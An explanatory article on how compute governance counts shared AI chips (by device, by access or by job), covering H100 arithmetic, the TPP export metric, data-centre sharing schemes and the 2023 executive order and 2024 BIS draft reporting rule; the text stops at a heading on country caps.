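# How to count shared AI chips for compute governance: by device, by access or by job

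## What does it mean to count computing power?

Computing power, or "compute", is the capacity of hardware to carry out arithmetic. Developers need very large amounts of it to train and run AI models. Governments use counts of chips or arithmetic operations to decide whom a rule should cover. For example, a rule may need to separate a leading AI laboratory from a small start-up, or an ordinary cloud customer from one that deserves a closer look. Some rules count hardware, others count the operations that went into one model, and a newer kind counts the capacity that a customer can reach over a network. If a company owns its chips and trains a single model on them, one count can be converted into another with simple arithmetic. But many AI chips are in data centres where they pass from one customer to another within hours, and there one count can be a poor guide to the others.

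*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general case for regulating AI through compute. Chips are physical goods, whereas anyone who has a copy of data or an algorithm can make another. A large AI data centre can draw as much electricity as tens of thousands of homes, which makes it hard to hide. Whoever holds the chips can lock a user out, inspectors can measure the chips' specifications, and a few companies dominate the key steps in making them. Sastry and colleagues argue that these properties help governments to see who is building advanced AI, to steer computing power towards some developers or uses, and to enforce prohibitions. Models trained with more compute have also tended to be more capable, and the amount used to train notable models has doubled roughly every six months since about 2010. Sastry and colleagues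 acknowledge that compute is still a rough proxy, because a small specialised model can be dangerous and better algorithms get more out of the same arithmetic. An official who finds a data centre on a satellite image also cannot tell from the image which models run inside it.

### Chips, tenants and jobs

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The common types are the GPU (graphics processing unit), originally designed for computer graphics, and the TPU (tensor processing unit). The examples below use the H100, a data-centre GPU announced by NVIDIA (2022). It is no longer the newest chip, but its figures are public and easy to check.

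A cluster is a group of accelerators that work as a single system. Sastry and colleagues include clusters whose parts are far apart, though most clusters sit in one data centre because communication over distance reduces efficiency. Few AI developers build their own clusters because the upfront cost is high. They often rent from a compute provider, usually a cloud company or a data centre operator. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) also counts firms such as Meta that supply chips mainly to themselves as compute providers, because otherwise an AI company could avoid a rule for providers by calling its own use internal.

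A tenant is a customer whose work runs on hardware that other customers also use. Inside a large company, the tenants may be teams. Tenants submit jobs, each of which is one piece of work, such as a training run or part of one. A program called the scheduler decides which job runs on which chips and when. A user's allocation is the chips or chip time that the scheduler or a contract assigns to them. A pool is a set of accelerators that the scheduler moves among users over time, with none reserved for any one user. For example, the same 500 chips in a pool might train a hospital's image model in the morning and run a bank's chatbot in the afternoon.

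Sastry and colleagues point out that computing hardware has a finite throughput, so two people cannot use the same computing power at the same time. But a chip that runs one tenant's work at noon can run another's at one o'clock, and over a month it may serve dozens of tenants. Adding up the chips each tenant used that month would therefore count the same chips repeatedly and give a total far higher than the number of chips in the building.

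### Rates and amounts

Computing power can mean an amount of work or the rate at which a computer does it. The amount is measured in FLOP, short for "floating-point operation", which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. The rate is measured in FLOP/s, or operations per second. People often confuse the two, partly because the abbreviations look alike. "FLOPs" could mean either, and a post on the forum LessWrong, *Avoid the abbreviation FLOPs, use FLOP or FLOP/s instead*, asks writers not to use it. A commenter there had to work out the meaning of "10²³ flops" in a sentence about GPT-3, a language model from 2020. It could only be an amount, because the fastest supercomputer at the time reached about 10¹⁸ operations per second.

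Data centres measure amounts of computing in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one accelerator held for one hour, whether or not it is busy. Researchers sometimes use the petaflop/s-day, which is also an amount, despite the "per second" in its name. It is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at 10¹⁵ per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. An H100 at full speed performs almost exactly that many in a day.

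### The speed of one chip

US export controls need a single number for how fast a chip is, and the number of operations per second will not quite do. Chips handle short numbers faster than long ones. An H100 performs twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so its speed depends on the format that one happens to pick. The measure in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the office in the Commerce Department that runs the controls, corrects for this by multiplying speed by length. Its name is total processing performance, or TPP:

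**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation**

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. Three further rules settle most disputes about what to enter: the speed is the highest that the manufacturer claims; if the chip works in several formats, the format is the one that gives the highest TPP; and the speed is the one for "dense" matrices.

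The word "dense" is easy to overlook. For 16-bit arithmetic NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second, with an asterisk. A datasheet from NVIDIA explains the asterisk: the figure assumes sparsity, and without it the speed is half as high. Sparsity is a feature for tables in which two of every four values are zero, so that the chip can skip them. Lockwood, in *peak FLOPS*, notes that the chip does not actually do twice as much arithmetic in this mode. The dense figure is therefore 1,979 ÷ 2 = 989.5 trillion operations per second, which already contains the factor of 2 for multiply-accumulate steps, and

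TPP of an H100 = 989.5 × 16 = 15,832.

Lockwood calculates nearly the same speed from the chip's design. An H100 has 528 tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices. Each performs 1,024 operations per clock tick, and the clock ticks 1.83 billion times a second, which gives 989.4 trillion operations per second. The 8-bit format also yields a TPP of 15,832, since the chip runs twice as fast on numbers half as long. The TPP is only 4,288 in 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists use more than AI developers do, but the rule uses the higher value.

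Using the asterisked speed would have given a TPP of 31,664. That mistake would have legal consequences, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) uses the same definition and sets one of its dividing lines for exports to China at a TPP of 21,000.

Under the US export regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, a licence applicant calculates the aggregate TPP of an export item by adding up the TPP of each chip. Ten thousand H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 158 million. This sum is still a theoretical rate, so it is the same whether every chip is working or the power is off. HPCwire's *ExaFLOPS; You Keep Using That Word* warns against confusing such sums with the speed a supercomputer achieves on a benchmark.

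### From chips to operations

To get from a rate to an amount one needs two more facts, how long the chips worked and how hard. Utilisation captures the second. It is the operations that a chip performs as a share of those it could perform at peak. Then

**FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds**

Together, 10,000 H100s have a peak speed of 10,000 × 989.5 trillion, or 9.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, they run at about 4.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. To perform 10²⁵ operations, they need about 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. That is about 7 million GPU-hours. For 10²⁶ operations, they need 292 days. Lawmakers have used both operation counts as thresholds for training runs.

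The 40% is an assumption. The hardware vendor D-Central puts typical utilisation in training at 30 to 50%, because the processor cores stall while they wait for data. A vendor's glossary is thin evidence, but the arithmetic shows how much hangs on the choice:

| H100s | Utilisation | Days to 10²⁵ FLOP | Days to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | 292 | 2,924 |
| 10,000 | 30% | 39 | 390 |
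| 10,000 | 40% | 29 | 292 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 23 | 234 |
| 100,000 | 40% | 3 | 29 |

Going from 50% to 30% adds more than five months to the larger job on 10,000 chips. It is also impossible to work out the number of chips from a developer's reported FLOP total without knowing how long the run took. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP may have occupied a thousand chips for most of a year or a hundred thousand for three days.

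GPU-hours combine the number of chips with the time they are used, so calculating total compute from them requires only the chip's peak speed and its utilisation. This makes ordinary billing records useful for estimating compute. Heim and colleagues think that compute providers could likely work out how much compute a job consumed from the billing records and basic technical data they already have on how customers use the hardware.

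Hardware runs at different speeds in different number formats, but people now use "FLOP" for all of them, as *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes. Suppose the developer in the example switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic and keeps utilisation at 40%. The cluster now reaches 10²⁵ operations in about 15 days instead of 29. Its aggregate TPP does not change, because TPP weights each operation by its bit length, while a plain count of operations does not. So the same engineering decision can count differently under a limit on TPP than under a limit on FLOP, even when no one shares any chips.

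### Three counts

Suppose a car-sharing club owns 50 cars and has 1,000 members, each of whom may book up to two cars at once. We could measure its driving capacity in three ways. Counting the cars in the garage gives 50, reading one member's contract gives two, and checking the odometer before and after a member's trip to the coast gives 300 kilometres. All three counts are correct, but using one in place of another leads to errors. Adding up the contracts gives 2,000 cars, though the club owns only 50, and counting the cars in the garage doesn't show how far the member drove.

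A device-based count measures how many AI chips exist, either as the number installed or shipped or as their summed peak speed. An access-based count covers the chips that a given user holds or can draw on. A job-based count covers the operations or chip time used for a given job or model.

These labels are plain descriptions, not terms of art. Sastry and colleagues distinguish only between measuring hardware and measuring the compute used to train a model. They hold that the two measurements serve different regulatory purposes that sometimes overlap, and that measuring hardware can support measuring training compute, since a cluster's specifications show whether it could have trained a model of a given size. Their scheme has no separate category for access, though they note that anyone who wants to run computations on AI chips must either possess them or, more commonly, rent them. Renting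 makes a third count necessary, because a renter may use thousands of chips without owning any. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule also takes account of remote access, requiring exporters who want a more favourable review of chip sales to China to list remote users with ties to certain countries.

The three methods can give very different counts for the same pool of chips. Suppose a provider has 10,000 H100s and 20 tenants, and each tenant's contract allows it to use up to 2,000 chips at a time. The device-based count is 10,000 chips. The access-based count is 2,000 chips per tenant, which adds up to 40,000 across all tenants, four times the number the provider has. If one tenant trains a model on 2,000 chips for 30 days at 40% utilisation, the job-based count for that model is 1.44 million GPU-hours, or about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A second tenant that runs no jobs that month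 has a job-based count of zero, but its access-based count is still 2,000 chips.

Of the three numbers, the 2,000 is the hardest to interpret because it is a maximum set by contract. If six tenants ask for their full share at once, the pool cannot serve them all, and the scheduler has to make someone wait. Whether a waiting tenant "can use" 2,000 chips depends on how the provider shares them out.

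## How do data centres share chips among users?

Some customers rent whole servers for months, and nobody else touches them. At the other extreme, programs from several users take turns on one chip many times a second. Between the two, operators run queues, rent out spare chips that they can take back at short notice, and let one team use another's share. These arrangements differ in what an operator can work out afterwards about who used which chips:

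| Form of sharing | Who has the chip at a given moment | What the operator can usually trace afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved servers | One customer, for days or months | Chip and customer, not always the jobs |
| Batch queue | One job, until it ends | Chip, user and job |
| Spot capacity | One job, until more important work arrives | Chip, user and job, in many fragments |
| Lent quota | One team's job, perhaps on another team's share | Team and job, but not from the quota itself |
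| Jobs that move or change size | One job, for the time being | User and job; the chips only from a log of every move |
| Models that take turns | One model, until another wakes up | How long each model held the chips |
| Hardware partition of a chip | Several jobs, each on a fixed part | Job and part of the chip |
| Time-slicing | Several jobs, in rapid turns | Chip and list of jobs, not how much each one used |

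### Reserved servers

Amazon (2024) describes a typical reservation in SageMaker HyperPod, its service for training large models. The customer states how much compute it needs, by when and on what budget. HyperPod proposes a plan, and once the customer approves it, HyperPod reserves the servers, sets up the cluster and runs the training jobs. The chips are easy to count because the agreement covers one customer, a number of servers and a set of dates. A customer that reserves 512 chips has access to all of them, even when they are idle.

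The provider may know much less about what happens inside the reservation. Amazon's HyperPod launches the jobs, so Amazon can keep a record of each one. But a customer who rents bare servers can install its own scheduler and divide the chips among forty teams, in which case the provider's records identify only the customer.

### Batch queues

In a batch queue, users specify how many chips each job needs, and the job waits until enough of them are free. Slurm is a common scheduler on research supercomputers. Cloud companies often use Kubernetes, an open-source system that packages work into "pods" of one or more programs that run together on one server. In the simplest setup, a job has its chips to itself until it ends.

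Queues leave good records. The Amazon Web Services guide *Allocating compute quota in Amazon SageMaker HyperPod task governance* includes a sample command for submitting a job, which gives the job's name, team label, queue, priority, server type and number of accelerators. If the operator also has the start and end times, it can calculate the job's GPU-hours. But the records don't necessarily show what the job was for. The job in the example is named "sample-job", and a user could give a very large training run a similar name.

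A user who is within quota may still have to wait when chips are free. Large training jobs usually need all their chips at once, so the scheduler allocates them together, which engineers call gang scheduling. Suppose ten servers with eight chips each have one free chip apiece. A job that needs eight chips in one server can't start, although ten chips are idle. *COMPASS-ABS* (2026) proposes a scheduler for shared training clusters to address this fragmentation, and attributes low use and long waits more to fragmentation than to a shortage of chips. The scheduler places jobs that need two, four or eight chips first and fits single-chip jobs into the gaps.

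Users can wait hours for chips. *GFS* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports on a production cluster of 10,365 GPUs in October 2024. The median eight-chip task waited 4.8 hours, 2.7 times as long as the median one-chip task. An access-based count would credit users with chips that they were still waiting for.

### Spot capacity

Operators rent out idle chips at a discount as "spot" capacity, on condition that they can take them back. According to Duan and colleagues, the discount is typically 60 to 90%, and the user may get 30 seconds' warning. In their cluster, the eviction rate for spot tasks averaged about 50% over four weeks, ranging from 2% in quiet hours to 94% between 10 a.m. and noon, when more important work came in. Their scheduler forecasts each organisation's demand, adjusts the amount of spot capacity on offer and evicts the tasks that are least disruptive to interrupt. It cut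 evictions by a third.

The number of chips a spot customer can use depends on the time of day. It might be several hundred at 3 a.m. and none at 11 a.m.

The scheduler's log still shows which job ran on which chip, even if one job appears as a dozen fragments. Bills are less reliable. Duan and colleagues note that a provider can't charge for a spot task that it evicts before the guaranteed time is up, so the chip time used by that task isn't billed. Heim and colleagues suggest estimating compute from billing records. This works well for reservations, but it would miss the unbilled hours unless the provider also kept the scheduler's log.

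### Quotas that teams lend to one another

A quota limits how many chips a team may use. Fixed quotas waste chips when one team's share sits idle while another team queues. HyperPod lets administrators set quotas that allow teams to borrow chips others aren't using. AWS says administrators can assign quotas by server or by individual accelerator. If a team gets two of a server's eight accelerators, HyperPod by default also gives it a quarter of the server's processor cores and memory, so several teams may share one server.

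Suppose two teams each have a quota of 32 chips. One has nothing to run this week, so the other borrows its share and runs a job on all 64. The quota table still lists 32 chips for each team, so finding out what each one used requires the job records, which list 64 for one team and zero for the other. HyperPod's lending takes place inside one organisation, which has bought the capacity and divides it up, so a list of Amazon's customers would show one customer with 64 chips the whole time.

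### Jobs that move or change size

Quotas are even looser in Singularity, Microsoft's scheduling service. *Singularity* (Shukla, Sivathanu and colleagues, 2022) describes a scheduler that treats hundreds of thousands of accelerators around the world as one shared cluster. A job that asks for 64 chips may get more or fewer, depending on how busy the cluster is, and the user pays only for actual use. While the job runs, the number of chips can change, and the job can move to different chips.

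This is possible because Singularity intercepts the program's commands and passes them to a separate process, the device proxy, which controls the chip. To move a job, the system waits until none of the job's parts are exchanging data, saves the memory of every part, and resumes the job on other chips, possibly in another region. The move takes tens of seconds. To shrink a job, the system makes several of its parts take turns on one chip. A program with 64 parts still has 64 parts when it runs on 16 chips, but it runs more slowly, and its author need not know that anything has changed. Shukla and colleagues put the overhead of the turn-taking itself at 2 to 3%. Operators can also reduce fragmentation by moving small jobs off half-full servers to make room for a large one.

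Singularity's customers buy a speed for their jobs rather than particular chips. In an illustrative table of service levels, the top level guarantees a job 95% of the speed it would have on dedicated chips, the middle level guarantees 70%, and the lowest guarantees nothing. A job that needs 100 hours on dedicated chips would take at most about 105 hours at the top level and 143 hours at the middle level.

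The user and the job stay the same, so the operator can still add up GPU-hours. For example, a job that uses 64 chips for ten hours and then 16 chips for ten hours uses 800 GPU-hours. But a list of the chips the job used no longer means much. Over a month, the job may have run on hundreds of chips in more than one region, though never on all of them at once, and the operator would need a log of every move to identify them.

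Singularity is an early design, and Amazon now sells a related feature. According to AWS, traditional training jobs stay on the chips they start with, even when others fall idle. AWS's *Introducing elastic training on Amazon SageMaker HyperPod* (2025) explains that engineers previously had to stop a job by hand, reconfigure it and restart it whenever the number of available chips changed. With elastic training, a running job can expand onto idle accelerators and shrink when other work needs them. Chip availability changes often because inference traffic rises and falls through the day and finished experiments release their chips.

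### Models that take turns

Demand for inference (running a finished model for its users) comes in bursts. A little-used model may get a flurry of questions and then nothing for an hour, while its chips sit idle. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Chinese company Ant Group that lets other models use those chips in the meantime.

When a model has had no request for a set time, such as 60 seconds, ModelLess puts it to sleep. This frees the GPUs' memory but keeps a copy of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) in the server's ordinary memory. ModelLess then wakes another model on the same GPUs. When a request for the sleeping model arrives, the second model has to be taken off the GPUs. For GLM-5.2, a language model that Shi and colleagues ran on eight GPUs, going to sleep takes about one second and waking takes about four seconds. Starting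 it from scratch takes more than four minutes, which is too long for someone waiting for an answer.

Both models could stay loaded at once, but Shi and colleagues calculate that the borrowing model, at 373 gigabytes, would fill a third of the memory on each of eight cards. They therefore hand over the whole group of cards, with only one model active on it at a time.

As a result, every second of GPU time belongs to one model, and the platform bills customers for the time that their models hold GPUs. The log would be long, however. In a simulation, Shi and colleagues replayed a week of real traffic from 1,100 cards with a 60-second limit, and each card returned to its original model about 99 times a day. Their live comparison ran on one server with eight GPUs.

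Access is harder to define than use. A customer can reserve capacity for a model that is asleep, holds no GPU and incurs no GPU charges. ModelLess has a reserved level, at which the platform admits only as many models as could all be awake at once, and an overbooked level, at which it may turn requests away when it is full. Customers at both levels might have eight GPUs on paper, but with different guarantees of being able to use them.

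### Several programs on one GPU

Many models are too small to need a whole GPU. NVIDIA's *Maximize AI Infrastructure Throughput by Consolidating Underutilized GPU Workloads* describes speech models that each occupy a GPU but use only a fraction of its memory. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the chip in hardware into parts, each with its own memory and processing units. A fault in one part doesn't spread to the others, and the operator can treat each part as a small GPU with one user. Multi-Process Service (MPS) leaves the chip whole and lets several programs run on it at the same time. With time-slicing, the programs take turns. In NVIDIA's test with a set of voice models, a GPU handled about 1.00 request per second with MIG and 0.76 with time-slicing.

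These methods work with ordinary schedulers and virtual machines. Microsoft has published instructions for sharing one GPU among Slurm jobs through MPS. Another Microsoft product splits a GPU among virtual machines, and from Windows Server 2025 an operator can move one of these virtual machines to a different server while it runs.

Time-slicing makes chips the hardest to count. An administrator turns it on in Kubernetes by setting a number of "replicas" for each GPU. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* gives the example of a machine with four GPUs and four replicas of each, which Kubernetes lists as having 16 GPUs. Under a different setting, Kubernetes lists the same machine as having zero ordinary GPUs and 16 shared ones. A separate label gives the correct number of physical chips, but an inspector who added up the capacity field across a data centre could overcount by a factor of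 four. Software can make the same error. According to AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS*, Karpenter, a program that adds servers to a Kubernetes cluster, counts each request for a slice as a request for a physical GPU.

A slice can also be more or less than a quarter of a GPU. NVIDIA explains that the GPU divides its time equally among processes, and that a pod can start any number of them. If one pod runs a single process and another runs three, the second gets three quarters of the time, although each requested one slice. Requesting two slices doesn't guarantee more time than requesting one.

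The operator can't work out afterwards how much of a time-sliced GPU each pod used. Pods that share a GPU all report the same identification number, and NVIDIA's monitoring software can't match its measurements to individual containers (the packaged programs inside a pod) while time-slicing is on. AWS warns that only measurements for the GPU as a whole remain available. The guide recommends time-slicing for lightly used inference services and for developers who share a machine, but advises against it for training because the constant switching wastes time.

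### Taking the GPU out of the server

Disaggregation changes the hardware itself, while the methods above only move work among chips that stay where they are. An ordinary server has a fixed mix of parts, for example eight GPUs and 96 processor cores. If two customers each rent one GPU and 48 cores, the other six GPUs cannot be used because no cores are left to run them. *DxPU* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) reports that customers of a leading cloud provider ask for very different mixes, so no fixed proportion suits everyone. Fixed servers are also awkward to repair and upgrade, since replacing one part means switching off the rest.

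DxPU, which comes from Zhejiang University and Alibaba, separates the GPUs from their hosts, the servers that give them work:

1. The operator puts the GPUs into boxes of their own, each GPU in a numbered slot.
2. A piece of hardware called a proxy plugs into every host and every GPU box, and a network connects the proxies.
3. When a host starts up, it detects what looks like an ordinary internal switch and sets aside memory addresses for GPUs that may arrive later.
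4. When a customer asks for GPUs, a management program finds free ones anywhere in the pool. It writes their box and slot numbers into a table on the host's side and the host's number into a table on the box's side.
5. The host detects the GPUs as if someone had just plugged them in. From then on, one proxy wraps each message in a network packet and the other unwraps it.
6. The GPUs work for that host alone until the customer releases them.

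Before DxPU, Takano and Suzaki's *Disaggregated Accelerator Management System for Cloud Data Centers* (2020) described a four-server prototype that attached GPUs to hosts over a network for each job and detached them afterwards. The prototype ran on top of an existing scheduler and was designed to work with Slurm and Kubernetes too. Assembling and dismantling the machines took 32 to 45% of the total time for a short job, but less than 0.2% for a long one.

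Scale was a bigger obstacle, because earlier commercial systems extended PCIe, the wiring that normally connects a GPU to its host, and could pool only a few dozen GPUs in neighbouring racks. DxPU uses network cables up to 100 metres long and can pool 512 GPUs, though He and colleagues tested it on 32.

The longer path causes delay. A round trip between host and GPU takes 1.2 microseconds in an ordinary server and 6.8 microseconds in DxPU, which limits how fast the GPU can fetch data from the host. It requests 128 bytes at a time and can have about 140 requests open at once, so

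**maximum fetching speed = open requests × bytes per request ÷ round-trip time**

This gives 140 × 128 bytes ÷ 6.8 microseconds, or about 2.6 gigabytes per second. He and colleagues measured 2.7 gigabytes per second, compared with 11.2 in an ordinary server. Much AI work slows only slightly, because it moves little data between host and GPU. Training ResNet-50, an image-recognition model, ran at about 93% of its normal speed on one GPU and 82% on eight. Programs that send the GPU many very short commands also slow down more.

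DxPU's tables identify each chip down to its slot and show which host is using it. But an inspector can no longer learn anything about a GPU's user from its location, because the host server contains no GPU and the box that contains the GPU may serve several hosts. The tables also have no column for time and show only current assignments, so a provider would need a separate log to look up last month's.

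He and colleagues report only a test run in a large cloud provider's data centre. More recent publications suggest that large operators mostly share chips through software and leave the GPUs in fixed servers. In the cluster that Duan and colleagues studied, the most powerful GPUs were installed eight to a server. Amazon's lending and elastic training are scheduling features, and ModelLess works on groups of cards within a server. Operators don't publish everything they run, so some may use disaggregated pools.

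### Why large training runs keep their chips

The newest hardware makes large blocks of GPUs harder to break up. Microsoft says the links inside a rack of 72 NVIDIA GB300 GPUs carry a total of 130 terabytes per second, or about 1.8 terabytes per second for each GPU. Between racks, each GPU has 800 gigabits (0.1 terabytes) per second, which is 18 times slower. The gap is ninefold if the rack figure adds up both directions, as is usual for these links. Vegas, a product manager at Microsoft, writes that a rack of the previous generation acts like a single massive GPU.

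Large training runs need those links. Thousands of chips work on one model and exchange results after every small step, so the whole run slows down when one chip is late and may stop when one becomes unavailable. If the operator lent five of a rack's 72 GPUs to someone else overnight, the work on the other 67 might have to pause or be reorganised. Developers therefore tend to hold whole blocks of chips for the full run, which lasted 29 days in the earlier example of 10,000 H100s and 10²⁵ operations.

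Requests in the cluster that Duan and colleagues studied match this pattern. In July 2020, 80% of pods requested only part of a GPU. By October 2024, nearly all requested whole GPUs, and 70% requested all eight in a server. Ninety per cent of tasks finished within 6.4 hours, but one in a hundred ran for more than 19.8 days. On the same number of chips, a 19.8-day task uses as much chip time as 74 tasks of 6.4 hours, so a few long runs can occupy much of a cluster while hundreds of short jobs run on the rest. Sharing matters most for those short jobs, for experiments and for inference. The move to whole GPUs suggests that time-slicing, which leaves the worst records, is little used in clusters like this one, though other operators may differ.

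Current schedulers could interrupt large runs more often than they do. Singularity can move or shrink any job, and HyperPod can now resize training runs. But Microsoft promises almost never to interrupt jobs at its top service level. The scheduler that Duan and colleagues built treats language model training as high-priority work and doesn't interrupt it.

Reinforcement learning is an exception, because part of the work is easier to share. A model produces many answers, a program scores them, and the training process uses the scores to adjust the model. Producing the answers is a form of inference and can run on separate GPUs. ModelLess reserves a minimum number of GPUs for this step and never takes them away, because a delay would leave the training GPUs, often a much larger group, idle. Any work beyond that minimum runs on borrowed GPUs and moves elsewhere when their owner needs them back.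 Shi and colleagues haven't yet tested this part of the system from end to end. If it works as they intend, some of the computation for training a model will run on GPUs nominally assigned to other customers' chatbots.

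## What do rules that count chips measure?

A pool of 10,000 H100s still has 10,000 H100s however schedulers move work among them and whoever uses them. Since 2023, US officials have designed three rules around counts of this kind: a reporting duty for very large clusters, a revised version of that duty, and a set of export caps for most of the world. None is in force, but each either defined or left open what it means to hold computing power that other people use.

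### The case for counting hardware

Sastry and colleagues make the fullest case for counting chips. They point out that chips are physical and measurable, and that a few firms dominate chip design, fabrication and extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuit patterns. A government that wants to know where the chips went can start by asking those firms.

Sales also leave records. An export rule of January 2025, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI policy documents as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), required exporters to attach a purchase order to each licence application. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would then generally license no more chips than the order listed. The bureau would have learned the buyer, the quantity and the destination before any chip left the country, without anyone having to inspect what the buyer ran. Sastry and colleagues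 list threats to privacy and leaks of commercial secrets among the risks of governing compute, and counting chips poses less of either risk than inspecting jobs.

The count also sets a ceiling on the pool's total computation, however the operator shares the chips. At full 16-bit speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. In that time, all the tenants together can't have completed more than three training runs of 10²⁶ operations, or six if they trained in 8-bit arithmetic. An official can work this out from the number of chips and a datasheet, without scheduler logs. But because the ceiling applies to the whole pool, it doesn't show whether one tenant came near it or a thousand tenants each used a small share.

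Sastry and colleagues differ widely over which, if any, of the policies they describe are desirable. They recommend excluding small amounts of AI computing and all non-AI computing from governance. The first US rule to count clusters set its threshold very high.

### The cluster test of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), told the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company, individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster". They had to report that the cluster existed, where it was and how much computing power it had. Until the department wrote its own definition, a cluster qualified if it met three conditions:

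1. The machines were in a single data centre.
2. Networking of over 100 gigabits per second connected them "transitively". If machine A has such a link to B, and B has one to C, then A and C belong together even without a direct link.
3. The machines had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI.

The third condition is a rate, so converting it into chips takes one division:

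**H100s needed = 10²⁰ ÷ peak operations per second of one H100**

This gives about 101,000 chips at the 16-bit speed of 989.5 trillion operations per second and about 50,500 at the 8-bit speed. The order didn't mention sparsity either, and using the datasheet's asterisked 8-bit speed, which assumes sparsity, lowers the count to about 25,300.

The right number depends on whether one reads the condition with the emphasis on "theoretical maximum", which suggests the fastest format, or on "for training AI", which suggests whichever formats developers train in, and those change. A company with 70,000 H100s in one building would have been over the threshold on the first reading and well under it on the second. A limit in TPP would have avoided most of this ambiguity.

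The threshold does fit the order's other main number, the 10²⁶ training operations above which a model also had to be reported. The hardware test covered organisations that could do a training run of that size in about a month at 40% utilisation, whether or not they planned to.

If a cloud company owns a pool of 110,000 H100s in one building and divides it among 300 tenants, the company is clearly the possessor and the tenants aren't, since each holds a few hundred chips for a few hours. The case is harder if a single AI developer reserves all 110,000 for six months. The developer has acquired a cluster in one ordinary sense, and it controls what the chips do, but it owns none of them. The section of the order that imposes the duty doesn't define "acquire" or "possess". A later passage, on foreign resellers of cloud services, uses the words "lessee or sub-lessee". The drafters had a term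 for renters but left it out of the cluster duty, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that they had owners and operators in mind.

A pool spread over several sites was easier to classify, and easier to keep out of the count. Suppose a company had 40,000 H100s in each of three data centres, all run by one scheduler. Together the chips would exceed 10²⁰ operations per second in either format, but no single site would, so the company would have had nothing to report. Microsoft's worldwide pool, Singularity, would have counted as one cluster per data centre, though it could be a single cluster under the broader definition that Sastry and colleagues use.

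The same condition also appeared in another part of the order, which told the department to propose a reporting duty for cloud providers whose foreign customers train very large models. Under the interim test, a model counted only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and ran on a cluster that met the three conditions above. On that wording, a model trained across three smaller sites would not have counted, however many operations its training used.

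Idle chips counted because the test used the cluster's theoretical maximum capacity. Chips used only to run chatbots probably counted too, because the phrase "for training AI" describes what the cluster can do, and an H100 used for inference one month could train a model the next.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to notes to the US Code on CustomsMobile.

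### The proposed reporting rule of 2024

Before the revocation, BIS had tried to turn the order's interim test into a standing regulation. It published the draft, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). BIS argued that the defence industry would need advanced AI, so the government needed to know how many US companies were developing it, planned to, or had "the computing hardware necessary" to do so. That reason had little to do with dangerous models, but it makes installed chips a sensible thing to count, because a survey of industrial capacity should include idle equipment.

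The draft kept the threshold and changed most of what surrounded it:

| Condition | Executive order, 2023 | Proposed rule, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Location | A single data centre | No condition |
| Networking | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Speed | 10²⁰ operations per second | More than 10²⁰ operations per second |
| Sparsity | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| What triggers a report | Acquiring, developing or possessing a cluster | Acquiring, developing or "coming into possession of" one, or planning to within six months |

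The words "without sparsity" ruled out the reading in which 25,300 H100s would be enough. A note specified that a multiply-accumulate step counts as two operations. The draft still didn't name a number format, so the number of chips needed could be either 101,000 or 50,500.

Two of the changes have opposite effects. The faster networking condition leaves out some older clusters, while dropping the location condition lets in pools that span several sites. The preamble doesn't explain either change. Whether the company's three sites of 40,000 H100s counted as one cluster would have depended on the links between them and on a small difference in wording. The condition is "networking of over 300 Gbit/s" in the preamble, but "data center networking of greater than 300 Gbit/s" in the regulation itself. A long-distance cable between two cities is networking, but an operator could argue that it isn't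 data centre networking.

The draft also did not specify whether 300 gigabits per second is the speed of one machine's connection or of a whole link between buildings. On the first reading, nearly any modern training cluster would meet the threshold, since each GPU in Microsoft's newest racks has 800 gigabits per second to the GPUs in other racks. On the second reading, one fast enough cable could join two data centres into a single cluster, and a company with cables between all its sites might have to count all its chips together. A company could also make two joined data centres count as separate clusters again by slowing the cable between them to 290 gigabits per second.

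The BIS draft defines about twelve terms but not "acquire" or "possession", so it is unclear whether renting chips counts. Coming into possession of chips would have triggered a report, and anyone who filed one would have had to confirm in each of the next seven quarters that there was nothing new. If a reservation counts as possession, a developer that rented 110,000 H100s for 90 days would have had to keep reporting to BIS for almost two years.

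After a notification, BIS would have sent the company questions to answer within 30 days. The questions had to cover four topics, all about models: training activities, the ownership and protection of model weights, safety tests, and other information on reliability and security. BIS could have asked for more, but a cloud company could have answered questions on these four topics without telling BIS which tenants used its cluster or for how long.

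The gap may have mattered little at a threshold this high. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the limits for models or clusters, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It estimated that the work would take all new respondents together 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each if there were 15. With so few companies, an official who wanted to know about tenants could have asked them directly. AGORA lists the same document (2024) as "proposed", not enacted, and the order that had called for the rule is no longer in force.

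### Caps on whole countries

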